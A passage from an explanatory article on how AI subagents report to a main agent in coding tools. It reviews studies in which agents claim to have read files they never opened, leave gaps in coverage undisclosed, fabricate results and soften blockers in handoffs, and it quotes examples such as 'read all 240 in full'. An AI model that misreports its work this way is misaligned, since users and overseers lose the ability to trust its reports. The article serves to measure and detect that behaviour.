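# When subagents mislead the main agent: vague summaries, false reports and how to check them

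## What a subagent is and what it sends back

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by calling tools. It reads files, searches the web or runs commands, gets the results back as text, and picks its next step. A subagent is a separate run of a model that an agent starts to do part of its task. The agent responsible for the whole task is the main agent, which developers also call the orchestrator, parent or lead agent. It writes instructions for the subagent and gets a short written report when the subagent finishes. Most people who encounter subagents do so in coding tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about these tools, linked to the documentation of several products in March and concluded that coding agents now widely support subagents.

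The main agent often sees only the subagent's report, not the work behind it. If the report is wrong, the main agent bases its next decision on false information about the task and may see no sign of the error.

### One delegation, step by step

The software around a model, which developers call the harness, runs tools, starts subagents and carries messages between agents. In Claude Code, the main agent delegates a task by calling a tool named Agent and giving it a text called the brief. According to Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, a guide for developers who build on the same software, the brief is the only content the main agent passes down, so it has to include any file path, error message or earlier decision that the subagent needs.

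The harness then opens a fresh context for the subagent. A context is the text a model can read when it produces its next output, and its length is limited. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, a new context contains a system prompt (the standing instructions for that type of subagent), the brief, the project's own instruction files, and a snapshot of the state of the code repository. It doesn't include the user's conversation with the main agent or the files the main agent has already read. Explore and Plan, two built-in subagents that research a codebase, also start without the project's instruction files, which keeps them fast and cheap.

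A subagent may open dozens of files and run dozens of commands, and every result goes into the subagent's own context. When it finishes, the harness copies its last message into the main agent's context as the report. The transcript, which is the full record of messages, tool calls and results, is saved in a separate file that Claude Code deletes after 30 days by default.

In *Proactive Agentic Orchestration*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) write the same exchange in symbols. At each round *t*, the main agent either finishes with an answer or delegates. To delegate, it specifies a tuple Φₜ, made up of a subgoal gₜ, a selection of context Cₜ, a set of tools Ωₜ and a budget of steps Bₜ. The subagent can use any tool in Ωₜ or take one extra action, Submit, which ends its run and returns a result oₜ. The main agent's state consists of its own past decisions and the results that subagents have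 submitted. Two subagents that submit the same words therefore leave the main agent in the same state, even if one read every file and the other read none.

Feng and colleagues are mainly worried about delay. They argue that in existing systems the main agent cannot readily detect trouble until the subagent stops or a preset condition is met, so a subagent can go on for dozens of steps with the wrong tools or an outdated goal. Their own system lets a subagent pause and ask for changes, and it raised task success by an average of 9.1% relative to the strongest alternative on three benchmarks. They measured task success, not the accuracy of the subagents' reports.

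Claude Code has one kind of subagent that doesn't start fresh, called a fork. It inherits the whole conversation so far, so it doesn't depend on a good brief. But as with any other subagent, its tool calls stay out of the main conversation and only its final result comes back.

### Why developers accept so little back

The usual reason for using subagents is to keep the main agent's context short. OpenAI's *Subagents*, the concepts page in its Codex documentation, describes two problems that arise when test logs, stack traces and exploration notes build up in the main conversation. Useful information gets buried ("context pollution"), and the model's performance drops as less relevant detail fills the context ("context rot"). The remedy is to move the noisy work to subagents, which return summaries.

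Subagents can also work in parallel, so independent jobs take only as long as the slowest of them. Price can be another reason to use them. OpenAI recommends a smaller model, gpt-5.4-mini, for quick scans and large-file reviews. The July 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* says that Explore used to run always on Haiku, the company's cheap model, but since version 2.1.198 has used the main agent's model by default, with a cap on the most expensive tier. The report therefore doesn't necessarily come from a weaker model than the one that reads it. Delegation doesn't necessarily save money overall either. OpenAI warns that subagent workflows use more tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) than a comparable run by a single agent. Delegation does reliably reduce the amount of text in the main agent's context.

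That saving lasts only as long as the subagent's transcript stays out of the main conversation. *The Orchestrator's Tax* (Garg, 2026), an essay on Martin Fowler's software-engineering site, describes a Claude Code session in which transcripts were pulled in. Garg, an engineer at Thoughtworks, had four subagents running on one refactoring job. Three of them took about twelve minutes in parallel, instead of nearly twenty-five in sequence. Then the main agent suggested checking on the subagents, and Garg agreed. The tool it used fetched a subagent's entire raw transcript, tens of thousands of tokens of intermediate reasoning and tool output, into the main conversation. A second status check did the same. The text then remained in the context for every later turn, whether or not it was still needed.

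When Garg asked the main agent to criticise its own handling of the session, it ranked these two checks as using more tokens than all the duplicated work of the four subagents. He had no token counts for the individual calls and treats the ranking as the main agent's own account. The transcript dumps did happen, and he later wrote a standing rule against fetching a full transcript to answer a small question.

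Garg's advice is sensible, but the transcript also records which files a subagent opened and which commands it ran. A main agent that follows the advice keeps its context clean but gives up its most direct view of the work. In Claude Code, the main agent can compromise by resuming a finished subagent, which still has its full history, and asking it another question. It can't do this with Plan or with Explore, the subagent Anthropic built for searching code, because both run once and return no identifier for resuming them.

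### What Claude Code and Codex return

In Claude Code, the report arrives under a header that marks it as subagent output and marks any instructions inside it as having no authority from the user. Before the main agent reads the report, the harness scans it for text that imitates the harness's own messages or mentions permission settings. The scan may add a backslash or a warning line, but it never removes or rewords anything. Because it looks for smuggled instructions, it would not catch a false statement about how many files the subagent read.

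By default, a subagent started from the main conversation runs in the background. The Agent tool immediately returns the status "async_launched", which only confirms the launch, and the report arrives in a later turn. If the main agent waits for the subagent instead, the call returns with the status "completed". Subagents can start their own subagents, by default up to three layers below the main conversation, and in an interactive terminal session only the topmost subagent's summary comes back. The main agent may then summarise the report again in its answer to the user, unless the developer has asked for the original wording.

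According to OpenAI's June 2026 documentation, Codex starts subagents only when a user asks for them. The set-up page, OpenAI's *Subagents*, says that Codex waits until all the requested results are ready and then returns one consolidated response. The page's sample request asks for a review of a code change, with one subagent for each of six concerns, including security and flaky tests, and a summary of each result. OpenAI's programming interface works similarly. In OpenAI's *Multi-agent*, a root agent combines the subagents' responses and gives the final answer. OpenAI's *multi agent* includes sample instructions for two subagents to extract changes from release notes and for the model to combine them into one summary. The instructions end with "Do not invent missing details."

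Codex has an experimental batch mode that returns more structured results. The user supplies a table, Codex starts one subagent per row, and each subagent must call a reporting tool exactly once. The developer can require fixed fields, such as a path, a risk and a summary. Codex then exports a table with a status and any error message beside each result. Fixed fields make missing answers easier to spot, but a subagent can still fill them with false information.

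### Reports that never arrive

Sometimes the main agent gets no report, or only part of one. The two products usually signal this explicitly.

| Product | What goes wrong | What comes back |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Claude Code, main agent waiting | A rate limit or server error cuts off a subagent that has already written some text | The partial text, with a note that the subagent did not finish |
| Claude Code, main agent waiting | The same error hits a subagent that has written nothing or has only called tools | An error message in place of a report |
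| Claude Code, background | An error from the model service ends the run | A failure notice with the error and the subagent's last output |
| Claude Code | The subagent reaches its limit on turns | Its output so far, with a "partial" mark (from version 2.1.246) |
| Claude Code | Twenty subagents are already running | A refusal to start another |
| Codex, batch mode | A subagent exits without calling the reporting tool | A row with an error in the exported table |
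| Codex, no user present | An action needs fresh approval and Codex cannot ask for it | The action fails and the main agent gets the error |

Codex's batch mode also sets a time limit for each subagent, 1,800 seconds by default. A less visible case can occur in applications built on Anthropic's developer kit when fork mode is off. In that setting, a subagent does not wait for the background subagents it starts. If it finishes before one of them does, the late report goes to the main conversation instead of to the subagent that started the work.

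A report can also arrive and go unused. In *Agent offers to run sub-agent but cant see results in 'user-visible summary'*, a post on the support forum of Cursor, another coding tool, a user called litecode described a session in which the main agent started a subagent to audit some forms. The main agent then said it could not see the subagent's checklist directly and set out to audit the files itself. The user stopped it, unwilling to pay for the same work twice. Someone replied that the main agent should be able to read the report and that the problem was likely a hallucination. Cursor tells the main agent that the user can already see the beginning of the result and that it should not repeat the result. The person replying guessed that the model, Claude Opus 4.7, had taken this instruction too strictly. This is one user's account and the cause is a guess, but if the guess is right, the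 harness delivered the report and the main agent treated it as missing.

Failures of this sort waste time, but a main agent that gets an error message has a reason to try again. A "completed" status means only that the run ended with a final message. The subagent may have written that message with half the job undone, and the status gives the main agent no reason to retry.

### Four faults in a report that does arrive

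In an invented example, a main agent is tidying the code of an online shop and plans to delete an old payment function, `charge_v1`. It asks a subagent to search 40 files for remaining uses. The subagent opens 31 of them, finds no call to the function, and replies "no remaining uses". But one of the files it never opened, a script that issues refunds at night, still calls the function. The main agent has only the subagent's reply to go on. If it deletes the function, the script will fail the next time it tries to issue a refund.

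The fault in this reply is an undisclosed gap, meaning unfinished work that a report neither mentions nor explicitly claims to have done. The subagent stopped at 31 files and didn't mention the other nine. Stopping there isn't necessarily wrong, because in Claude Code the main agent chooses a level of thoroughness for each Explore search, from "quick" to "very thorough", and a quick search may leave files unread. "No remaining uses" arguably implies a full search, and a main agent would probably read it that way. It still counts as a gap rather than a false claim because implied claims are hard to count, while a checker can compare an explicit claim with the transcript.

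If the subagent had written "I searched all 40 files and found no remaining uses", its reply would contain an overclaim, which is a claim to have done work that the agent's own transcript shows it did not do. Most measurements of overclaiming so far cover agents' reports to users, and far fewer cover subagents' reports to a main agent.

A fabrication is a fact, result or event that an agent reports without having observed anything to support it. Suppose a subagent that never looked at the project's history had replied "no remaining uses; the last call went out in the March clean-up". The March clean-up would be a fabrication. The original "no remaining uses" is not quite a fabrication, because the 31 files without a call give it some support. The categories can overlap. If a subagent runs no tests but reports that it ran the test suite and 212 tests passed, it has overclaimed the work and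 fabricated the number.

A report can also be accurate but too vague to act on. "The function looks mostly unused" may fairly describe what the subagent saw, but the main agent can't tell from it whether the function can be deleted or which file to check next. Whether a report is too vague depends on the decision, and the same sentence would be enough if the main agent only wanted to know whether a clean-up was worth planning.

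An honest mistake is different from all of these. Suppose the subagent does open all 40 files, searches each one for `charge_v1`, and reports that it found no match. The refund script builds the function's name while it runs, by joining "charge_" to a version number from a settings file, so the full name never appears in its text. The subagent's report is true and matches the transcript, but the main agent may still delete a function that the shop needs, because the search missed the refund script's call to it.

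Comparing the report with the transcript can reveal a gap, an overclaim or a fabrication, but finding an honest mistake requires comparing the report with the code itself. If the nine unopened files had contained no call, "no remaining uses" would have been correct by luck, and the gap would have been just as large. Neither comparison requires deciding whether the subagent meant to deceive anyone. If the main agent had listed only 31 files in its brief, a subagent that read all 31 and named them in its reply would have done its job, and the error would be in the brief.

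## How details are lost in instructions and summaries

A brief can also leave out something the main agent knows. The main agent has to guess which parts of what it has read a subagent will need, and the subagent makes a similar guess when it writes its report. A wrong guess can mislead the reader about the task, even if every sentence is true.

### A field name missing from the brief

*AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) measures the loss of detail in the brief itself. In the benchmark, a model must build a working software agent for an imaginary business. A main agent interviews a simulated business user, works out what the user wants, and delegates the programming to a coding subagent. The subagent starts each call with only the brief and the files in a shared workspace. The main agent's standing guidance tells it to be clear and specific and to include relevant context,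 but doesn't tell it to copy technical specifications word for word.

Three of the seven tasks involved attached documents. According to the main agent's system prompt, the content of each document would arrive in a field called `file_data`, in base64 (a way of writing any file as plain characters). A program that looks for a different field name won't find the document. In one build, Claude Opus 4.8 was the main agent and had to produce an agent that reviews documents for policy violations. It told its subagent to expect an optional list of files and said that the document text was "whatever is in the input". The subagent wrote code that looked for fields called `content`, `data` and `b64`, so the finished program never read the contract it was meant to review. It scored 0.37 out of 1. In another build of the same task, the main agent told the subagent to decode the file data from base64,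 and that build scored 0.50.

When a program can't read its attachments, the main agent may have left the field name out of the brief or never learned it, or the subagent may have had the name and still written bad code. Srivastava and colleagues told these cases apart by searching the records for the literal name. They counted a hand-off loss if the main agent had the name but never included it in a call to a subagent, an elicitation gap if the main agent never obtained the name, and an implementation error if the subagent received the name and failed anyway. They also counted an implementation error if the main agent passed on the name only after the subagent had written the code, so their figure for hand-off losses is a lower bound.

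Details were lost in the hand-off in 29 of the 292 builds that contained code (about 10%). All 29 losses involved the attachment field, and they affected 23% of the 126 builds with attachments. In another 25 failures, the program's responses lacked fields that the business required. The main agent had never asked the user for those fields in 19 of these cases, while in the other six the subagent had them and still left them out. Someone who saw only the broken programs might have blamed the coding subagent for nearly all of these failures.

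The policy-review task accounted for 24 of the 29 losses, probably because its specification had no separate section on input format. Builds of that task with a hand-off loss averaged 0.18, against 0.44 for the rest. The missing name probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because weaker models lost it more often and also tend to build worse programs. GPT-OSS-120B lost the name in 8 of 18 attachment builds, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in 4 each, and Opus 5 and Kimi K3 in none. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 never failed to read attachments when they worked in Claude Code and Codex, where the agent that wrote the code could read the specification file itself. Srivastava and colleagues plan to give their own subagent a specification file.

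That would fix the field name. But they chose the field name because it is easy to search for. A brief can just as easily omit a business rule, a test condition or something the user said in passing, and nobody can count those losses with a text search. So the 10% is not an estimate of how often briefs leave out something important.

### Four claims about 59 actions

The two most detailed measurements of what is lost in agents' reports come from coding agents reporting to users. The rates may differ for subagents, which report to a main agent instead of a user and follow different instructions.

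Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared agents' final messages with logs of their tool calls in a collection of 5,851 sessions, recorded while developers worked on their own projects. On average, a final message referred to 9.4% of the agent's actions. The median session had 59 actions, and the median final message made four claims. When they gave a model only the final message and asked it to reconstruct the log as a list of action types, such as reading, writing and running commands, its lists scored 0.20 on average, where 1 would be a perfect match.

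The one-in-eleven figure overstates the problem, because the method matched each claim to at most one action. A sentence like "I updated the six test files" could cover only one of the six edits, and a report with four claims about 59 actions could not have scored above 7%. Users also rarely need to hear about every file an agent opened. It is more worrying that a thin report was almost no sign of trouble. In sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, reports omitted only about 1.6 percentage points more of the log than in other sessions.

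Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tried to measure how many claims were unsupported, but their validation check failed. They had used a language model to judge the claims that simple matching rules couldn't settle. When they coded 99 of these claims by hand, without seeing the model's verdicts, they found support in the log for 36%, while the model had found support for 67%. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect, was only 0.185. They therefore draw no conclusion from their rate of unsupported claims. Their study is evidence that reports omit actions, but not that they contain false claims. The failed check doesn't undermine the omission figure, because an overly generous judge can only increase the number of actions a report appears to mention.

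Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that when an agent followed its stated plan, the order of steps in its report matched the log. The further it departed from the plan, the more its report resembled the plan instead (a rank correlation of 0.55 over 2,327 sessions). The measure is coarse, since it reduces a handful of claims to six types of action, and it doesn't measure intent. They didn't test whether subagents' reports resemble the plan in the same way, but if they do, the main agent may mistake its own instructions for an account of what happened, because it has often written the plan into the brief.

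### Mentioned, but not enough to use

In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a reader can work from an agent's reports, which counting mentioned actions doesn't show. They again studied reports to users. Coding agents worked on 37 known bugs in open-source Python projects, and the study examined four points in the work: after the agent had investigated, written a fix, run tests and assessed the remaining risk. For each point, a model wrote questions about the state of the work, such as what had failed or what a script was for. The same model scored 92.7% on 4,799 of these questions when it answered from the full record and 52.0% when it answered from the agent's accumulated reports.

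The agents themselves scored 93.6% on the same questions, so they still had the information but had left it out of their reports. This is a good reason for a main agent to resume a finished subagent and ask a follow-up question, where the harness allows it. But the main agent has no reason to ask about a risk it doesn't know exists. In one run on Django, a web framework, the agent worked out that under certain custom settings, a user who changed their password and then opened the site on another device could get a server error instead of a normal logout. Its reports never mentioned this.

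Failed attempts are lost in the same way. Most of the information that readers couldn't recover was about failures, plain facts and progress. A main agent that doesn't know about a failed approach may send the next subagent to try it again, or may trust a fix that failed an earlier check. Even for the 30 bugs that hidden tests confirmed as fixed, reports trailed the full record by 34.8 points at the last stop, just after the agent's risk assessment.

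Two people examined a sample of 195 pieces of information that readers had failed to recover from the reports. They estimated that the reports left out 34% to 42% of such information entirely and mentioned 55% to 59% of it without enough detail to answer the question. In another Django run, for instance, the agent wrote two test scripts with different purposes. Its report mentioned a test with a fake `psql` (a database program) but didn't identify the scripts or explain what each one did. When Xu and colleagues added a bare mention of the missing item to reports like this, it made no measurable difference. Adding evidence from the record raised scores by 18.9 points over the bare mention, although the researchers knew the correct answers when they chose that evidence.

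The gap doesn't seem to come from using the same model to write the questions, answer them and do much of the grading, though that could favour exact names and other details that a reader may not need. The gap was 39.8 points when a separate chain built on DeepSeek's models was used on the same runs, and 36.1 points on questions that two models independently rated as relevant to a supervisor's decisions.

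### How "may" becomes "is"

Words that limit a claim's scope or certainty are among the most useful in a report and the easiest to cut. "No calls in the checkout code" becomes "no calls", and "the timeout may cause the crash" becomes "the timeout causes the crash". The shorter sentence is still grammatical and on topic, so a main agent that never saw the longer one can't tell that anything is missing.

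Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, measured how often models change the certainty of a claim when they rewrite single sentences. The study used scientific findings and radiology reports and did not involve agents. When asked simply to paraphrase a scientific finding, five models changed how certain it sounded in 37.5% to 64% of cases. When asked to write in the style of a newspaper, two of the models did so in about 75% of cases. Most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise the certainty as to lower it. In one case, a radiology report gave a chronic lung disease as one possible explanation for extra space behind the breastbone, and Qwen3 8B rewrote the sentence to give the disease as the explanation.

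Repeated paraphrasing can make this worse. A Claude 4.5 model made 20% of the medical sentences sound more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five. For scientific findings, most of the change came in the first paraphrase. A nested subagent's finding may be paraphrased several times before it reaches the user. These percentages are rough. Belem and colleagues used a model to judge which of two sentences sounded more certain, and although it matched the average human judgment better than a typical person did, the 129 people in their comparison agreed only weakly with one another. Prompts designed to preserve the original level of certainty reduced the distortion but did not remove it.

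Summaries can also make a finding sound broader than it was. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. The study looked for results about particular participants that had become claims about people in general, past findings restated in the present tense, and findings turned into recommendations. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B broadened conclusions in 26% to 73% of cases, while the Claude models' summaries did not differ significantly from the original abstracts. Summaries contained more broad conclusions when the prompt asked the model to avoid inaccuracies than when it simply asked for a summary. The newest models in the study date from early 2025, so the rates may not hold for current ones, but nothing suggests that a main agent can fix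 the problem just by asking for accuracy.

Changing how randomly a model picks its words isn't a dependable fix either. Peters and Chin-Yee found fewer broad conclusions at the least random setting, while Belem and colleagues found that the model distorted certainty more when it always chose the most likely next word. They tested different models and measured different kinds of change, so both results may be right.

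A subagent that searches the research literature may start from text that already overstates the findings. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) reports that, in some fields, one language model judged a paper's main result to be stronger when it read the abstract than when it read the discussion. *SciZoom* (2026) found that hedging words became 22.8% less common in machine-learning abstracts after language models came into wide use, though authors may have changed their style for other reasons.

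### When a requirement becomes a remark

The most dangerous qualifier to lose is one that forbids an action for now. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied this loss in messages between agents, using invented office tasks. One agent reviewed a request against the full policy and identified something that blocked it, such as a missing security approval for a document to be sent to an outside company. A separate model call wrote a handoff, and an executor without access to the full policy read it and chose an action. The executor is in much the same position as a main agent reading a subagent's report, although the work moved along a chain instead of back to the agent that had delegated it. The reviewer found the blocker in all 1,296 runs, so later failures couldn't be due to a missed problem.

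Sun and colleagues split a blocker into four parts: the order to stop, the condition that must be met first, the person or body that can resolve it, and what to do in the meantime. They counted a blocker as deactivated if the handoff dropped these parts or turned the order to stop into a caveat. In the example of the missing approval, the approval still appeared in the handoff, but as a formality that shouldn't hold up the deadline. The executor acknowledged that the approval was missing and asked to send the document anyway.

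| How the handoff treated the blocker | Blocker deactivated | Executor chose a forbidden action |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Carried it over directly (control) | 0% | 0% |
| Compressed it over several simulated steps | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Compressed it but kept a fixed set of fields | 27.8% | 0% |
| Left the approval for the next agent to sort out | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Repeated that the risk was low | 76.4% | 33.3% |
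| Folded it into an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Cited a similar case as a precedent | 38.3% | 24.2% |

The experiment shows how readily a model writing a handoff will soften a blocker that another agent has already identified. Its figures don't measure how often ordinary handoffs fail, because the researchers set up each kind of pressure on purpose. They also told the executor to treat an explicit blocker as a reason to stop and a caveat as no obstacle, so an executor that went ahead after reading a softened warning was, in a sense, doing as instructed. Results also varied widely between models. Across all conditions, GPT-5.4-mini never chose a forbidden action, while DeepSeek V4 Pro in its thinking mode did so in 58.3% of runs.

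A handoff can lose important details even when the outcome is good. In a separate comparison, light summaries deactivated the blocker in 25% of runs but led to no forbidden actions. The handoff labelled "normal" deactivated it in every run, and the executor then chose a forbidden action in 54.2% of runs. The two procedures also differed in framing, so the number of summarising steps alone may not explain the increase.

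Sun and colleagues also tried repairing 64 handoffs, most of them damaged. When they put all four parts back, executors recognised the blocker in 99.2% of runs instead of 6.2%, and forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to zero. In a related test with freshly written handoffs, adding only the order to stop also brought forbidden actions down to zero, but adding only the missing condition left them at 73.4%. Executors needed to read that the missing approval blocked the action, not just that it was missing. Telling the executor to check for authorisation first also nearly eliminated forbidden actions, but it didn't repair the handoff, so the next agent to read it would have to make the same check.

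### One search, three reports

In the earlier search for `charge_v1` in the online shop's code, the subagent opened 31 of 40 files and missed the refund script. It could report the search in at least three ways.

| Version | What the subagent writes | What the main agent can decide |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Vague | "I looked through the code and `charge_v1` seems to be mostly unused." | A clean-up is worth planning. It can't delete the function yet, and it doesn't know where to look next. |
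| Precise, but silent about the gap | "No calls to `charge_v1`. Checkout uses `charge_v2` (`checkout.py`, line 88), and the only other mention is a comment in `cart.py`." | Deletion looks safe. If it goes ahead, the next refund fails. |
| Complete | "No calls to `charge_v1` in 31 of 40 files, searching for the exact name. Not opened: the nine scripts in `jobs/`." | It should hold off deleting the function and have the nine scripts searched. |

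The precise version is the most likely to cause harm, because the subagent did find no calls and the line number makes the search look careful. The vague version at least gives the main agent a reason to ask for more. Adding just the number 31 to the precise version would have helped, because the main agent had asked for a search of 40 files and could have noticed the difference.

The complete version is about as short as the precise one. It leaves out the line number and the comment, which the main agent doesn't need for this decision, and describes the limits of the search instead. The main agent can also tell from the words "exact name" that the search would miss a name assembled while a script runs.

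A short report isn't a fault in itself, since describing all 31 files would undo much of the saving from delegation. Xu and colleagues have some evidence that writers can use the same space better. When a model that could see the full record rewrote agents' reports at roughly the original total length, readers' scores rose from 67% to 75%. They caution that this doesn't show agents would write better reports on their own. Length still has some value, as readers who saw everything on the terminal, nearly four times as much text as the reports, scored 21.5 points higher than those who saw only the reports.

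How much a subagent can safely cut from its report depends on what the main agent will do next. The subagent can't know that unless the brief includes the reason for the search. A brief like "find remaining uses of `charge_v1`" leaves the reason out.

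## Reports that claim unfinished work or invent findings

A subagent can claim to have finished a search it abandoned halfway, even if it knows why the main agent wants the search. When agents report to users, they often make false statements about their work or leave things out, at least when the work is long and tedious.

### Reviews that skip files

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked coding agents to review folders of files, then compared what the agents claimed to have read with what they had actually read. Their test, OverclaimBench, has five scenarios. In three, the agent looks for problems in code by auditing the security of a billing service, reviewing a cloud infrastructure set-up, or deciding whether a payments service is ready for release. In the other two, it checks a collection of mathematical proofs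 or plans a software team's upcoming work from a backlog of tickets. Each folder holds 100 to 519 files for review and contains one to four planted defects, such as a fraud alarm that triggers no response.

The agents could have read everything. Their tools worked, and even the largest folder fits in the context window of every proprietary model in the test. The instructions asked each agent to explain the scope of its review but did not pressure it to claim that the review was complete.

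Eight proprietary models ran in the tools developers normally use with them, such as Claude Code and Codex. Four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, ran in Claude Code. Each model attempted each scenario 20 times, except Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused the three code scenarios. That left 1,140 runs.

To measure reading, the researchers identified every line that appeared in only one file of a folder. A file counted as touched if at least one of these lines appeared in an agent's tool results, whether the agent or a subagent had opened the file or found the line in a search. This test is lenient because a single line is enough to count a whole file, but agents still left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of runs.

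Claude Opus 4.8 then compared the final message and saved report from each incomplete run with the list of files the agent had touched. It labelled the run an admission if the agent disclosed that its coverage was partial, an omission if the agent did not disclose this, and an overclaim if the agent claimed to have fully read files it had never touched.

| What the agent did | Share of the 1,140 runs | Planted defects missed |
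| :- | :- | :- |
| Touched every file | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Admitted a gap | 13.3% | 76.8% |
| Left a gap undisclosed | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| Falsely claimed a complete review | 35.9% | 58.2% |

Smyth and colleagues call a run misleading if it ends in an omission or an overclaim. Of the 774 incomplete runs, 80.4% were misleading, with rates for individual models ranging from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna. When Opus 5 left a review incomplete, it always either admitted the gap or claimed the review was complete. Grok-4.6 rarely made an explicit false claim, but it didn't mention the gap in 54 of its 82 incomplete runs.

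In the most extreme example, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs and wrote that it had read all 240 "in full". Omissions can be harder to spot. GPT-5.6-terra truthfully reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments service. But an agent can compile a file without reading it, and GPT-5.6-terra had not opened 85 of the modules. Opus 5's report on one proof review was much more useful. It said that it had read 74 proofs line by line and called 113 unread ones "the main gap in what I'm telling you".

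Agents that overclaimed missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that touched every file. In one release check, Opus 5 wrote that it had read all 221 modules, "not a sample", but it had touched only 175, and the one defect it missed was in a file it had never opened. Agents that admitted a gap missed the most defects, probably partly because admissions were more common in the proof review, where the defects were hard to notice. Admissions are still useful, because a user who learns that 113 proofs are unread can have someone read them.

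A model can also misreport a file it has read. In a separate trial, Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single faulty proof and asked for its approval. In some runs, the model restated the faulty step in corrected form without mentioning the change, then approved the proof. It also stated that every step had a justification, although the faulty step had none. The researchers suggest, only as an interpretation, that the model may have described the proof it expected instead of checking the one it had.

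The percentages describe demanding reviews and don't apply to agents' work in general. Smyth and colleagues made the folders large and spread the defects across connected files, partly because simpler folders didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They also developed the scenarios mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against it. The use of a model as judge is a smaller concern. Opus 4.8 judged every incomplete run eight times and gave the same verdict each time for 91.1% of them. Most disagreements were about whether a misleading report was an omission or an overclaim. Consistent verdicts can still be wrong, but the judge's task was fairly simple because it already had the list of untouched files.

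### When the main agent has to delegate

Some models in OverclaimBench often started subagents without being told to, and others never did. To isolate the effect of delegation, Smyth and colleagues ran another 1,200 reviews with six Claude and GPT models. They instructed the main agent to give substantial parts of the review to subagents and combine their findings in half of the reviews, and to do all the work itself in the other half.

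Delegation led to better reviews. On average, agents touched 97.3% of the files when they had to delegate and 86.9% when they worked alone. Delegation also raised the share of planted defects they reported from 49.9% to 69.6% and reduced the number of incomplete reviews from 342 out of 600 to 195.

However, when reviews with subagents stayed incomplete, the main agent misled the user in 93.8% of cases, compared with 80.7% when agents worked alone. Across the six models, the main agent failed to disclose the gap in 83% to 100% of these incomplete delegated reviews. The exact figures for single models are uncertain, since Opus 5, for example, left only six delegated reviews incomplete. The increase came from the Claude models, because the GPT models already misled users in more than 90% of their incomplete reviews without subagents.

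With delegation, the number of misleading reports fell from 276 to 183 because more reviews were complete. Admissions fell much further, from 66 to 12, so the misleading share of reports on incomplete reviews rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. Incomplete reviews with subagents had missed about 8% of their files on average, against about 23% for those without. A main agent may find it easier to overlook a small gap, so the rise in the percentage doesn't isolate delegation's effect on honesty.

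All these figures concern the main agent's final report to the user. Smyth and colleagues counted the files that subagents touched, but they didn't grade the subagents' reports. A main agent that falsely claimed full coverage may never have assigned some files to a subagent. It may also have left out a gap that a subagent honestly reported, or repeated a subagent's overclaim. The results don't show how often each happened.

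Subagents probably overclaim sometimes too, since they run the same models with much the same tools, and main agents often use them for this sort of reading. But a subagent has fewer files to read, which should make it more likely to finish, and it writes for a different reader. The 80.4% figure may therefore not apply to subagents.

Some main agents that delegated did report full coverage truthfully. In one release check from the original test, Claude Fable 5 assigned the 221 files to six subagents. It said it then rechecked every serious finding against the source. The transcript showed that the subagents had read every line, and the final report included all four planted defects.

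### Eleven kinds of false or unsupported claim

Counting files can reveal only one kind of false claim. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) studied a wider range in agents' reports to users. They searched *SWE-chat*, a public dataset of about 6,000 sessions in which open-source developers worked with coding agents, for cases where a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted that it was wrong or unsupported. They compared 339 such claims with the records of the work and identified four categories and eleven subtypes.

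| Category | Share of claims | Subtypes (number of claims) | Example |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Overstated success | 69.3% | Part of the job missing (110); fails under a condition it should handle (71); a partial step treated as proof that the whole thing works (56) | An agent wrote "Done" after sending its changes to the wrong repository |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | Wrong result of a check (21); wrong account of an action (13); wrong quantity (11) | An agent reported 14 pending to-do items when there were 10 |
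| Faulty technical explanation | 12.4% | Unproven cause (25); incorrect technical rule (17) | An agent blamed one audio component for a silence that it hadn't traced to any component |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | Wrong object (13); wrong version (12); wrong source (3) | An agent called a new fix "deployed and healthy" on the strength of a check on the old version |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims belong in more than one category.

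Many of these claims followed real work. The agent that wrote "Done" had merged the changes and passed 225 tests, but the changes had not reached the place where the user needed them. Another agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real program. The test succeeded in 19 milliseconds, so the agent assured the user that the plugin should start normally, but the plugin hung on the user's next attempt. A third ran a code checker, kept only the output lines containing the word "Checked", and reported "All clean", although those lines showed only that the checker had run. A main agent could easily believe a report with details like these, because the tests and commands in it are real.

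In the audio example, a delegated assessment suggested, with appropriate caution, that the component might not be receiving sound. The agent that used this assessment stated as fact in its final report that the component carried no audio and caused the silence. This is only one case, but it shows that a false statement in the final report doesn't have to come from the agent that did the delegated work.

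Yang and colleagues call any false or unsupported claim about an agent's work and its results "unfaithful". Besides overclaims, the term can cover honest mistakes, such as an incorrect technical rule. A claim that goes beyond the evidence counts as unfaithful even if it later turns out to be true.

Yang and colleagues identified their 339 claims only after users noticed them, so those claims can't show how common such problems are. To get a rate, they drew a separate random sample of sessions and checked 435 work reports against the records that preceded them. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24%), and three or more in 57. They caution that this rate describes their sample and is not an estimate for the whole dataset. They also used the categories to build an automatic detector.

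### Why the rates range from 1.8% to 80%

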